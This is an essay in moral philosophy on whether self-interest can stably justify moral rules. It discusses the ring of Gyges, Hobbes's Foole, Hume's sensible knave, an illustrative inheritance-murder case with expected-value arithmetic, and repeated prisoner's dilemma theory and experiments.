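# Can moral values justified by self-interest be stable?

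## What it means to justify values by self-interest, and why they might be fragile

Most people think they should not kill, should keep their promises and should deal fairly with others, but philosophers have long disagreed about why. One old answer is that living this way benefits the person who does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, ancient moral philosophers mostly asked which life is best for the one who lives it, and largely took for granted that a person's strongest reason is always to advance his or her own well-being. They therefore had to explain why a person should be moral, since morality seems to concern the interests of other people. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle replied, in different ways, that virtue is itself part of living well. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued instead from the advantages of peace and cooperation, an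 approach David Gauthier revived in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

Critics of all these views make a common complaint. Values that rest on self-interest, they say, are fragile: they give way whenever wrongdoing pays.

Most people treat the rule against killing as a constraint, meaning that it forbids killing even when killing would serve one's aims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* gives the example of a young man who would inherit millions by murdering his rich uncle. Suppose that this nephew leaves his uncle alone and sincerely thinks that he ought to. His reasons are that he would otherwise face prison, his relatives' anger and the difficulty of getting on in life once nobody trusts him, and he believes there are no other reasons. The nephew accepts self-interest grounding, the view that a moral value has no justification except its benefit to the person who holds it.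 His uncle might not be safe if those reasons no longer applied.

### Origin, justification and motive

It is easy to confuse how the nephew came to hold his rule, what justifies it, and what moves him when he obeys it. These can all differ. His parents may have taught him the rule with scoldings and rewards, and the value of his uncle's life may justify it. But ordinarily he may not murder his uncle because he is fond of him and the idea never occurs to him.

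Philosophers of action draw similar distinctions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a normative reason favors an act, a motivating reason is one for which somebody acts, and some reasons explain an act without doing either. In the entry's example, a finance minister has a good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might instead introduce the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in child obesity would still justify the tax, but it wouldn't be her motive.

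A child may at first want only its own comfort, learn that being kind to others brings comfort, and end up wanting to be kind. Even if kindness develops this way, that does not make the adult's kindness selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out, explaining how people acquired a concern for others does not show that the concern is really for themselves.

Justification and motive can differ in a more troublesome way. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people, being in different places at different times, need to pool what they know, and so need one another to be accurate and sincere. That gives them a practical interest in valuing truth for its own sake. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) calls this pattern "self-effacing functionality", in which a practice is useful only because people do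 not engage in it for its usefulness. Someone who told the truth only when it was useful would be a poor contributor to the pool. The benefit comes from the pooling, so it is not quite self-interest in the nephew's sense. Still, the example shows that a value might be justified by its benefits and yet fail to produce them when people hold it for that reason.

The view that self-interest grounds moral values is a claim about what justifies them. Its defender can say that the nephew ought to respect his uncle's life because doing so is good for the nephew, and still hope that he will act from affection rather than calculation. The charge of fragility is easiest to state in the simplest case, where the nephew thinks only of prison and his motive is the same as the justification.

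### Self-interest and the theories that appeal to it

A person's self-interest is whatever makes their life go better for them. Philosophers have three main accounts of self-interest, and the choice among them affects what the nephew has to lose.

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more its pleasure exceeds its pain. Murder would then be bad for the nephew if his fear and guilt outweighed his enjoyment of the money. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any experience, such as writing a great novel, without the user knowing it was an illusion. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, which suggests that they want more from life than pleasant experience.

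Desire theories hold that a person's life goes better the more their desires are satisfied. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it would satisfy many desires but seems to do the addict no good. Desire theorists therefore tend to give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or to the desires one would have if fully informed. In discussions of egoism, they usually also count only self-regarding desires. Otherwise, anyone who helped a stranger because they badly wanted to would count as acting in their own interest.

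Objective theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or virtue, are good for a person whether or not he or she wants them. If virtue is one of these things, the nephew makes his own life worse by killing, even if he doesn't mind. Critics find this hard to believe of someone whose desires all favor killing and don't rest on any factual mistake.

Several theories base what people ought to do on self-interest. Ethical egoism is the view that an act is morally required if and only if, and because, it maximizes the agent's self-interest. Other moral theories may require the same act, and the act may also happen to serve the agent best, but the ethical egoist adds that this benefit is what makes it required. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what one ought to do, without saying that the "ought" is a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism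 concludes that ethical egoists do best to defend rational egoism instead. Critics can dispute whether a theory that never demands an uncompensated sacrifice is a moral theory, but rational egoists don't need to claim that theirs is one.

People often confuse rational egoism with a popular rival, the instrumental theory, which holds that one ought to do whatever best satisfies one's preferences, selfish or not. On the instrumental theory, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he wants above all to save his comrades may be acting rationally. The rational egoist has to call him irrational, unless survival would have been worse for him than death.

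Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. The nephew agrees not to kill others, they agree not to kill him, and everyone has less to fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the theory is supposed to show that morality would be rational even for people who have no concern for one another, and Gauthier calls preferences that take no interest in other people's interests "non-tuistic".

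Contractualism, despite its similar name, has a different basis from contractarianism. It holds that moral rules are those that one can justify to each person as an equal. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, argues that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The uncle could reasonably reject a principle that allowed heirs to kill for an inheritance, so killing him would be wrong, whatever he can offer or threaten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the two views differ over why people wish to justify themselves to others. Contractarians see that wish as strategic, a means of getting others to cooperate, while contractualists see it as part of being a moral agent.

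All of these are claims about what people ought to do, whereas psychological egoism claims that each person in fact has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. The usual counterexample is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. A psychological egoist can reply that he did what he most wanted to do, but so does a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade to save himself. A theory that calls both equally selfish no longer distinguishes selfish acts from unselfish ones. Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy and helping are further evidence against psychological egoism.

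The debate about whether self-interest can justify moral values does not depend on psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act from self-interest. If people sometimes act for the sake of others, we can still ask what reason they have to do so. Even if they never did, that would not show that self-interest justifies their conduct, just as frequent imprudent choices don't show that prudence is a mistake. Psychological egoism matters mainly because, if it were true, nobody could come to care about another person for that person's own sake, and those who justify values by self-interest would lose one of their more promising replies.

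### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the modern discussion relies on a simple game called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, each gets a token sentence on a minor charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent.

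The same structure can arise wherever people could harm each other. For example, two households living beyond the reach of any police can each leave the other in peace or attack it. In the table, the number before the comma is household A's payoff and the number after it is household B's. Payoffs measure self-interest, so higher is better.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
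| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the peace, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking. Attacking is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 1, when both could have had 3 by keeping the peace.

This result depends only on the order of the four payoffs. With these particular numbers, each household also gains more from its neighbor's restraint than it loses by its own. A household loses either 2 or 1 by restraining itself (3 in place of 5, or 0 in place of 1), and gains either 3 or 4 from its neighbor's restraint (3 in place of 0, or 5 in place of 1). This feature led Gauthier to give the prisoner's dilemma a central place in his moral philosophy. If everyone keeps a rule against killing, each person gains more from the rule than they lose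 by restraining themselves.

Suppose that the two households meet and solemnly agree to keep the peace. The payoffs in the table have not changed, and 5 is still more than 3, so each still has a reason to break the agreement. Contractarians call this the compliance problem, and the American philosopher Jean Hampton presented it as a dilemma for Hobbes. He needs to explain why people without a government fight, but whether the cause is greed and fear or the reasoning that A and B followed, it will also lead them to break the agreement.

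The table describes a single encounter, and people who expect to meet again have more to consider. But Hampton's question applies to any view on which the reason for keeping a rule is the same kind as the reason for breaking it.

### The fragility argument

People who call a value "stable" may mean either of two things. A value is reliable if the agent acts on it in every case where it applies, including unusual ones. It is stable under reflection if it survives the agent's full understanding of why he or she holds it. A man who has never thought about why he does not kill may be perfectly reliable until someone persuades him that the only point of the rule was his own safety. The nephew knows exactly why he respects his uncle's life and is untroubled by the reason, but his reliability is doubtful.

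The charge against self-interest grounding concerns reliability first, and it can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. The agent has reason to keep a constraint only if, and because, keeping it benefits him or her.
2. In some cases, breaking the constraint benefits the agent more.
3. The agent can recognize some of those cases.
4. A rational agent acts on the balance of reasons.

A rational agent who accepts a moral constraint out of self-interest will therefore break it when they recognize that doing so serves their interest, so others cannot rely on them to keep it.

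Imagine that the uncle falls ill and the nephew nurses him alone. One night the nephew could kill him, and any doctor would attribute the death to the illness. Weighing reasons ordinarily means comparing different kinds of considerations, so one would expect the nephew to weigh the money against his uncle's life. But under premise 1, the uncle's life counts only insofar as the nephew benefits from it. He therefore weighs the inheritance against a small risk of discovery and whatever remorse he expects to feel, and according to premise 4, he acts on the result.

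Such cases may be rare, but the argument does not depend on their being common. If the uncle understands how his nephew thinks, he has reason to worry every night, because he cannot see the nephew's calculation and so cannot tell which night is the exception.

Premise 2 has a good deal of support. Egoists usually defend decent behavior by arguing that people who ignore others' interests soon find that others won't cooperate with them and may attack them. But this argument does not cover victims who can neither cooperate nor retaliate, or gains large enough to outweigh any later loss of trust. It also does not show that egoists must really care about others, since a convincing pretense will often satisfy people. Plato had already raised this problem with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so able to do wrong undetected. Many later philosophers could say that wrongdoing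 is never in a person's interest because they believed God had ensured that virtue always benefits the virtuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism, it is much less clear what they would have said without that belief.

The most direct reply from defenders of self-interest grounding is to deny premise 2. They can point to the usual penalties (punishment, a ruined reputation, a life spent guarding a secret) or argue, with Plato and Aristotle, that a murderer loses something more valuable than anything he could inherit. A variant of this reply supposes that the nephew changes. If he comes to love his uncle, killing him is no longer in the nephew's interest. Whether premise 1 survives depends on how this change is described. It survives if the uncle's death would simply make the nephew's own life worse. But if the nephew now has reason to protect his uncle for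 his uncle's sake, as the instrumental theory allows, then self-interest may explain why he was right to become such a person, but it is no longer his only reason for refraining.

Others accept that wrongdoing is sometimes in the agent's interest but deny premise 3, that the agent can recognize when it is. Epicurus and Hobbes both argued along these lines. The nephew thinks that the doctor will suspect nothing, but many murderers have thought the same and been caught. Somebody who trusts his own judgment about when a wrong would benefit him may do worse over a lifetime than somebody who never considers it. This reply assumes only that human foresight is limited, but it has to hold for the clearest cases as well as the doubtful ones, which is a lot to ask.

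The remaining replies dispute an assumption in premises 1 and 4, that reasons attach to single acts. Egoists can apply their standard to rules or character traits instead, and ask which kind of person it is in their interest to be. Gauthier argued that it is in a person's interest to be disposed to keep agreements with others who are so disposed, even when cheating would benefit that person more, and that acting on such a disposition is rational. On this view, the nephew should not ask whether this particular murder would benefit him. Critics have asked why he should not, if he acquired the disposition only for its benefits.

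Two other objections would remain even if one of these replies succeeded. Suppose killing were never in anyone's interest and everyone knew it, so the nephew could be relied on not to kill his uncle. He would still be sparing his uncle for his own benefit. The philosopher H. A. Prichard held that this is the wrong sort of reason, because nobody thinks the duty to help a drowning child exists because helping benefits the rescuer. Nicholas Southwood makes a related objection to contractarianism. Someone who breaks a rule that rests on self-interest has reason to be angry with himself for acting irrationally but, it seems, no reason to feel guilty toward the person he harmed.

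The other objection concerns people who have nothing to offer and no means of retaliating. A rule that exists for mutual advantage covers those who can contribute something or make trouble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism lists the severely disabled, the global poor and animals among those it might exclude. The worry is that the rule may not apply to such people at all, rather than that the agent will someday break it. If the uncle were helpless, friendless and of no use to anybody, it is unclear whether the rule would constrain the nephew.

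## Cases in which wrongdoing seems to pay

Premise 2 of the fragility argument is that breaking a constraint sometimes benefits a person more than keeping it. Philosophers usually test it on three characters: a shepherd in Plato's *Republic*, a "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan* and the Scottish philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave". Plato, Hobbes and Hume introduced these characters in order to answer them, but many readers have found the challenges more convincing than the replies.

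### The shepherd, the Foole and the knave

In Book II of the *Republic*, Socrates says that justice benefits the just person both in itself and through its results. Glaucon, who is pressing him to prove it, answers that most people see justice as a burden they accept for its results, like medicine or physical training. *Ring of Gyges* (Morris and Singpurwalla 2013) explains that Glaucon supports this with a story about how justice began. In the story, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others without being punished, and the worst is to be wronged without being able to take revenge. Most people are too weak to be sure of the best and are afraid of the worst, so they agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it.

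Glaucon then imagines somebody who is no longer weak, a shepherd in Lydia who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. The shepherd gets himself sent to the king as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone who had the ring would behave like this, however just they had been before. He also claims that they would be right to, and that people would privately think a man wretched and foolish if he had the ring and left other people's property alone. The claim that everyone would behave like this is independent of the claim that they would be right to. Everyone might use the ring out of weakness and be wrong to do so, or leave it unused out of habit when they had good reason to use it.

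In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people escape a state of war by making covenants, or binding agreements, and that justice consists in keeping them. He presents a character called the Foole, who accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but doubts that breaking them is always unreasonable. The Foole says each person has to look after his own survival and contentment, so it is reasonable for him to keep or break a covenant depending on which benefits him more. The Foole doesn't believe in God, so he has no divine punishment to fear.

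The Foole is most confident when the prize is big enough to put the winner beyond other people's blame and power. Hobbes's example is an heir who kills the reigning king, his own father. Hobbes also cites a rule from the English jurist Edward Coke's commentaries that if the rightful heir stands condemned for treason and the crown passes to him, the condemnation lapses at once. An heir who became king by murder might therefore escape the legal penalty for his crime. Hobbes complains that through such reasoning "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue".

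Hobbes does not count promises as covenants if neither side has any assurance that the other will perform. The hard question arises when one side has already performed, or when some power can compel performance. Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole* models the challenge as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. Suppose household A has already disarmed and kept the peace, and household B must now choose. With the payoffs given earlier, B gets 3 by keeping the peace and 5 by attacking. When the two chose at the same moment, B could defend attacking on the ground that A might attack first. Now B has nothing to fear from A, and the extra 2 is its only reason to attack. If A can foresee this, A will not disarm, and both will end up with 1.

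A century later, in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that virtue nearly always serves the interest of the person who has it. He allows one possible exception, justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and good faith. A "sensible" (intelligent) knave may think that an occasional act of dishonesty will add a good deal to his fortune without doing much damage to society. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks that the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

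Pigden argues in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that the knave can answer the obvious objections. Society would collapse if everybody stole, but the knave's thefts will not make other people steal. He does not set a bad example either, because nobody finds out what he does.

### Why the knave is the hardest to answer

| | Shepherd | Foole | Knave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Certain | Not needed if the prize is power | Likely, and he judges it case by case |
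| **Gain** | A throne | At the extreme, a throne | A useful addition to his fortune |
| **Opportunities** | As many as he likes | One great one in the main example | Many over a lifetime |
| **Has the victim already kept an agreement?** | Glaucon does not say | Yes, in the cases Hobbes thinks matter | Often, as when he betrays a trust |
| **Does the social order survive?** | Yes, under a new king | Doubtful, since others may copy him | Yes, and he relies on it |

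Someone who wants to show that wrongdoing is never in the wrongdoer's interest can answer Plato's story of the shepherd by saying that rings of invisibility don't exist. They can answer the Foole by saying that men who seize thrones tend to die violently, which is roughly Hobbes's reply. Neither answer works against Hume's knave, who needs no ring and doesn't want a throne. He already accepts most of what a defender of honesty would try to prove: thieves often go to prison, a bad reputation is harmful, and commerce depends on trust. That is why he is honest most of the time. Better evidence that honesty is usually in his interest would only help him decide when to be honest.

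To answer Hume's knave, one has to show either that honesty is in his interest even in his exceptional cases or that he would do better not to look for exceptions. Hume doubted that any argument would satisfy a man who felt no reluctance at the thought of villainy. But unlike the shepherd, who knows that nobody can see him, the knave has to estimate his chances of escaping detection each time, and he can misjudge them.

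Later writers have made the Foole more like the other two. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (2015) argues that the Foole most worth considering breaks covenants covertly and over a long period. Vanderschraaf's *The Invisible Foole* (2009) describes a character who, like the shepherd, can do wrong unseen and, like the Foole, worries only about how others might punish him.

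Secrecy is not always necessary either. Pigden finds sensible knaves throughout Jane Austen's novels, including Mr Elliot in *Persuasion*, who is ungrateful, grasping and deceitful and does rather well. In a society with sharp differences of class or sex, a knave can treat his equals and superiors decently and exploit everyone else, and the people whose good opinion he needs will hardly mind.

### A killing for an inheritance

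The shepherd and the heir both kill, whereas the knave steals and defrauds. Hume hardly had murder in mind when he wrote of cheating "with moderation and secrecy", but a person could take the knave's attitude to the rule against killing. He would agree that murder nearly always ruins the murderer, refrain for years for that reason, and watch for an exception.

The exception might not even require violence. In *De Finibus* (*On Ends*), the Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero reports an example from the Greek philosopher Carneades. You know that a snake is hiding in a certain spot, and a man whose death would benefit you is about to sit on it. You would act wickedly if you said nothing, but nobody could convict you.

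Suppose the nephew with the rich uncle is a sensible knave. He pays his debts and is good to his neighbors. Years ago his uncle paid for his education in return for a promise to look after him in old age. Now the uncle is gravely ill, and on Monday he will sign a new will that leaves everything to a hospital. On Saturday night they are alone. The nephew could give him an overdose of a medicine he already takes, and the doctor, who has been expecting the death for months, would sign the certificate without investigating.

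We can put rough numbers on the nephew's interests. Say that the inheritance is worth 100 to him, and that prison, with the loss of the inheritance, would cost him 1,000. Killing his uncle would also cost him 40 in remorse and loneliness whether or not anyone found out. Leaving his uncle alone counts as 0. If *p* is the chance of detection, killing is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* − 40 = 60 − 1,100*p*

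to the nephew. This is more than zero whenever *p* is below about 5.5 percent, or one in eighteen. If he puts the risk at one in a hundred, he expects to be better off by 49.

If the nephew would feel nothing afterwards, killing is in his interest at any risk below about 9 percent. If the estate is worth 200 and his remorse stays at 40, killing is in his interest at any risk below about 13 percent, so a larger estate puts the uncle in more danger. If the nephew's remorse and loneliness would be as bad for him as the inheritance is good, killing is never in his interest.

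The figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the murder would not benefit the murderer has to say which figure is wrong. People usually dispute the figure for risk, which murderers tend to underestimate, or the one for remorse.

Cicero describes men who seem to have felt little remorse. In *De Finibus*, a dying man makes one Sextilius his heir on the understanding that he will pass the estate on to the man's daughter. Sextilius denied that anyone had asked him to. Nobody believed him, but he kept a very large inheritance and, according to Cicero, who was there as a young man, lost no sleep over it. In *On Duties*, Cicero tells of men who forged the will of a rich Roman, Lucius Minucius Basilus. They named Crassus and Hortensius, two of the most powerful men in Rome, as joint heirs to make the will harder to challenge. Both suspected the forgery and took the money anyway, while the nephew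 whom Basilus had meant to be his heir inherited only his name.

None of these men killed anyone, and Cicero could not know what Sextilius felt. Cicero was also arguing against the Epicureans, who held that wrongdoers never have peace of mind, so a cheerful wrongdoer helped his case. But the Epicureans' claim was about all wrongdoers, so one who really had peace of mind would refute it.

### Whether invented cases prove anything

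Many people first object that nobody has a ring like the shepherd's. Cicero heard this objection from certain philosophers, evidently Epicureans, whom he calls decent but not very sharp. They valued justice for the peace of mind it brings, and argued that no wrongdoer can be certain of escaping detection. They therefore thought a ring that guaranteed escape was impossible and saw no need to discuss it.

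Cicero thought that philosophers who dismissed the story of Gyges' ring as impossible had missed the question. He was asking what they would do if they could hide their wrongdoing, not whether they could. If they say that they would do whatever served them best, they admit that they are criminals at heart. If they say that they would still refrain, they concede that wrongdoing should be avoided for its own sake. In Cicero's own version, a man could put his name into rich men's wills by snapping his fingers. Cicero says that a good man would never do it, even if he were sure that nobody would suspect him, but that Crassus would dance in the forum if he were given this power.

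Modern scholars disagree about how much this proves. Gilbert, in *Cicero the Philosopher at Work*, thinks it matters somewhat if Epicurean ethics fails in some alternate reality, because Epicurus had said without qualification that nobody can live pleasantly without living justly. Epicureans could limit this claim to the world as it is, but Epicurus seems to have been reluctant to do so. The later Greek writer Plutarch reports that Epicurus asked himself whether a wise man who knew he would escape detection would break the law, and replied that it was hard to give an unqualified answer.

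Woolf (2013), in *Cicero and Gyges*, is more doubtful about impossible cases. The Plato scholar Terence Irwin defends the ring of Gyges as an exaggerated version of something familiar, since everybody can sometimes get away with doing wrong. Woolf replies that nobody can be certain of getting away with it, and that the shepherd's certainty makes his situation different from ours. Christopher Shields also defends impossible cases, saying they can teach readers about their own motives. Woolf wonders why the lesson should trouble anyone if the case can never arise.

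I think whether it matters that the ring of Gyges is imaginary depends on what one is testing. Suppose somebody says that the only reason not to kick a dog is that it might bite. He is committed to saying that there would be no reason not to kick a dog that couldn't bite. It doesn't help him that every dog has teeth, because we were asking about his reason. In the same way, anyone who says that the only reason not to kill is the bad consequences for the killer is committed to saying that, without those consequences, there would be no reason left. The ring removes the consequences so that we can see whether we believe this, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that no such ring exists.

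Whether a case could actually happen matters a great deal if we want to know how people will behave. The ring case doesn't show what the nephew will do among real doctors and police. It therefore bears on premise 1, which is about the agent's reasons, but doesn't support premise 2, which needs cases that could happen.

Cicero's question, "what would you do?", doesn't distinguish what someone would do from what he has reason to do. An Epicurean might truthfully answer that he would leave the ring alone because he no longer wants riches or power. That answer describes his habits, but he might still have no reason to refrain. Woolf adds that Epicureans lose these desires largely by reflecting on the anxiety of pursuing riches and power, and that the ring would remove this anxiety. Glaucon's claim that the shepherd was right to kill is more relevant because it concerns reasons.

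Even as a test of reasons, a far-fetched case can mislead if it changes several things at once. Gauthier set the ring aside because its owner would no longer be a human being in the relevant sense. Woolf answers that we have no firm idea what would count as going beyond human nature. But besides hiding its owner, the ring frees him from most of his dependence on other people. Someone who thinks the shepherd had no reason to spare the king may be responding to that power rather than to the secrecy. The uncle's bedroom is a better test because the low risk of detection is almost the only strange thing about it.

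Someone who justifies morality by self-interest can also accept that the shepherd, with nothing to lose, had no reason to spare the king. He may add that we recoil from this only because we have always lived in a world where killing is dangerous to the killer. This position is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary rule against killing, which makes no exception for people who cannot be caught.

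### How much a rare exception matters

If nights like the nephew's Saturday are very rare, it may seem too strict to call his restraint unreliable. People call a train service reliable even though some of its trains run late.

The comparison works for small promises. A knave who broke one promise in ten thousand would be a better business partner than most honest people, and he could compensate the person he let down. Killing is different because even one killing can't be undone. If there were a one in ten thousand chance each night that the nephew would gain by killing his uncle, the chance of at least one such night in ten years of nursing him would be 31 percent. A person who killed once in a life of eighty years would keep the rule against killing on more than 99.99 percent of days, yet if everyone did the same, there would be as many murders as people. Long before that, people would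 take precautions, and they would be worse off living behind locked doors among suspicious relatives.

The nephew's restraint fails when the doctor is careless, the house is empty and the estate is large, which is exactly when his uncle has no other protection.

The defender can fairly reply that people who think killing is wrong in itself also kill, out of rage or fear or when drunk, and perhaps more often than a careful egoist would. Which group kills more often is a question of fact that an invented case cannot settle. But the killings differ in kind, because someone who kills in a rage usually acts against what he himself takes to be his reasons, and a moment's thought might have stopped him. The nephew acts on his reasons, and more careful thought would only help him choose when to kill.

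Pigden notes that Hume thought anyone designing a government should treat every man as a knave, although most men are not, and arrange matters so that self-interest leads even knaves to serve the public. This is good advice for dealing with ministers and bankers, whose accounts somebody can inspect, but it helps the uncle less, because his nephew will wait for a night when nobody is there to check.

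## How far reciprocity and reputation can support moral rules

Hume's knave and the nephew both look for wrongs that will have no consequences for them. Most wrongs do have consequences for the wrongdoer, because the two parties will meet again and the victim will remember. Someone who grounds morality in self-interest can therefore deny premise 2, that breaking a constraint sometimes benefits the agent more than keeping it, by arguing that cheating leaves the agent worse off once we count the cooperation it loses. Game theorists have worked out the conditions under which this argument holds.

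### The price of one attack

Suppose the two households in the prisoner's dilemma face their choice repeatedly, with a probability δ (delta) of another round after each one. The payoffs are the same as before. Each household gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, and if only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Household B follows a strategy that game theorists call Grim, keeping the peace until A attacks and then attacking in every later round.

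If A always keeps the peace, it gets 3 in this round, has a probability δ of getting 3 in the next, a probability δ² of getting 3 in the one after that, and so on. The expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If A attacks now, it gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the peace is at least as good for A when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Write T for the payoff from attacking a peaceful neighbor, R for the payoff when both keep the peace and P for the payoff when both attack. The same steps then give the general condition

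δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) survey economists' experiments on this condition in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They note that Grim is the strongest possible punishment for cheating, so if δ is below the threshold, no milder threat from B would keep A peaceful either.

When δ is 0.5, the households can expect to meet only twice in all, yet that is enough to give people who care nothing for each other a reason to keep the peace.

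The threshold for δ rises with the gain from attacking. If attacking a peaceful neighbor yields 50 instead of 5, δ must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, and the households must expect to meet more than 24 times. Unless they are certain to meet again, a large enough prize makes attacking the better choice. At a δ of 0.9, household A keeps the peace when the prize is 20 and attacks when it is 22. The Foole's crown and the nephew's fortune are therefore good examples of prizes that could defeat reciprocity.

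If the attacker gets 50 and the victim gets 0, as in this example, the households would do better to take turns attacking each other than to live in peace, and textbooks usually rule out such payoffs. We can avoid this by supposing that the victim loses 50. The threshold stays at 47/49 because the victim's payoff does not appear in the formula. A's reason to keep the peace depends on what A stands to gain now and lose later, so the harm to B matters to A only through how B responds.

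Patience matters as much as the chance of meeting again. If A cares only half as much about the next round as about this one, a 90 percent chance of another round counts the same as a 45 percent chance, and A will attack even for a prize of 5. Someone desperate for money this week may care this little about the future, even if he expects to live beside his victim for years.

### Stable arrangements that nobody would call fair

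The same reasoning supports many arrangements besides peace. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies such that nobody gains by being the only one to change. The folk theorem applies when players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again. Any pattern of outcomes that the game allows can then result from an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than they could secure whatever the others did. Either household can secure 1 by always attacking, so any pattern that gives both of them more than 1 on average can result from an equilibrium.

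In one possible arrangement, household B keeps the peace in every round, while A alternates between keeping it and attacking. If B ever fights back, or A ever attacks out of turn, the other attacks in every round from then on. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. When δ is 0.9, B can expect a total of about 14 if it submits to an attack and only 10 if it fights back, so it submits. A can expect about 39 if it waits its turn and only 14 if it attacks early, so it waits. Neither household can do better by changing its conduct alone. Pigden's knaves, who treat their equals decently and exploit everybody below them, can rely on this kind of arrangement as long as their victims would lose more by resisting than by submitting.

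Permanent war is an equilibrium too, since a household whose neighbor always attacks does best to attack as well. Showing that people would not gain by breaking a fair rule against killing therefore does not show that self-interest favors that rule over other equilibria. People who grew up under an unfair arrangement may have just as good a reason to keep to it.

### When both sides know which round is the last

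So far the households have never known whether a round was their last. Suppose instead that both know they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round neither has future dealings to protect, so both attack. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they know that keeping the peace then won't prevent an attack in the tenth, and they attack in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two rational households never keep the peace. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

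The argument that selfish people won't cooperate in dealings they know will end may seem too strong, since people do cooperate in such dealings. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues offered one explanation, that each party is unsure what the other is like. If A thinks there is some chance that B will cooperate for as long as A does, A may do well to cooperate until shortly before the end, even if A is entirely selfish. This gives selfish people a reason to behave well for most of a relationship, but not at its end.

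The nephew is in the last round of his dealings with his uncle, who will change his will on Monday and die within months. He can expect no more favors from his uncle, so any loss he suffers from the murder must come through other people.

### Tournaments and experiments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these ideas famous with two computer tournaments, reported in 1980. He invited people to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against one another, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first tournament, 14 game theorists entered strategies for a game of fixed length. The second had 62 entries, some from readers of computer magazines, and each game had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after every round, so nobody could know which round would be last. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won both with one of the simplest entries, Tit for Tat,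 which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Tit for Tat never scores more than its opponent in a single game. It won Axelrod's tournaments by scoring well with many different opponents, and it might have done worse against another set of entries. The tournaments also show little about how people behave, because, as Dal Bó and Fréchette remark, successful strategies may or may not be popular.

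Economists study what people do in these games by paying volunteers to play them. Typically, pairs play at computers for small sums, and after each round the computer decides at random whether the game continues, with a probability the players know. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start again. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers that used such designs or single-round games, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They compared games in which δ was high enough for lasting cooperation to be an equilibrium with games in which it was too low. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round.

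| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ below the threshold** | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| **δ at or above the threshold** | 51 | 49 | 53 |

In one experiment, players who had no selfish reason to cooperate mostly stopped cooperating once they had some experience. Dal Bó's earlier *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found four times as much cooperation when a game had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round as when it had a single round.

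But about half of the players defected in the first round even when cooperation could have lasted. One reason is that the threshold assumes A to be certain that B will cooperate. Suppose that A thinks B equally likely to follow Grim or to attack in every round. If S is the payoff of a household that keeps the peace and suffers an attack, A then needs a δ of at least

(T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The stricter test raises the minimum δ for the original households from 0.5 to 0.6. If an attack brings the attacker 50 and costs the victim 50, the minimum is 0.98, and the households must expect to meet 50 times. The victim's payoff matters to A under this test because A may be the victim. In the pooled data, 56 percent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game when δ passed the stricter test, and 16 percent when it did not.

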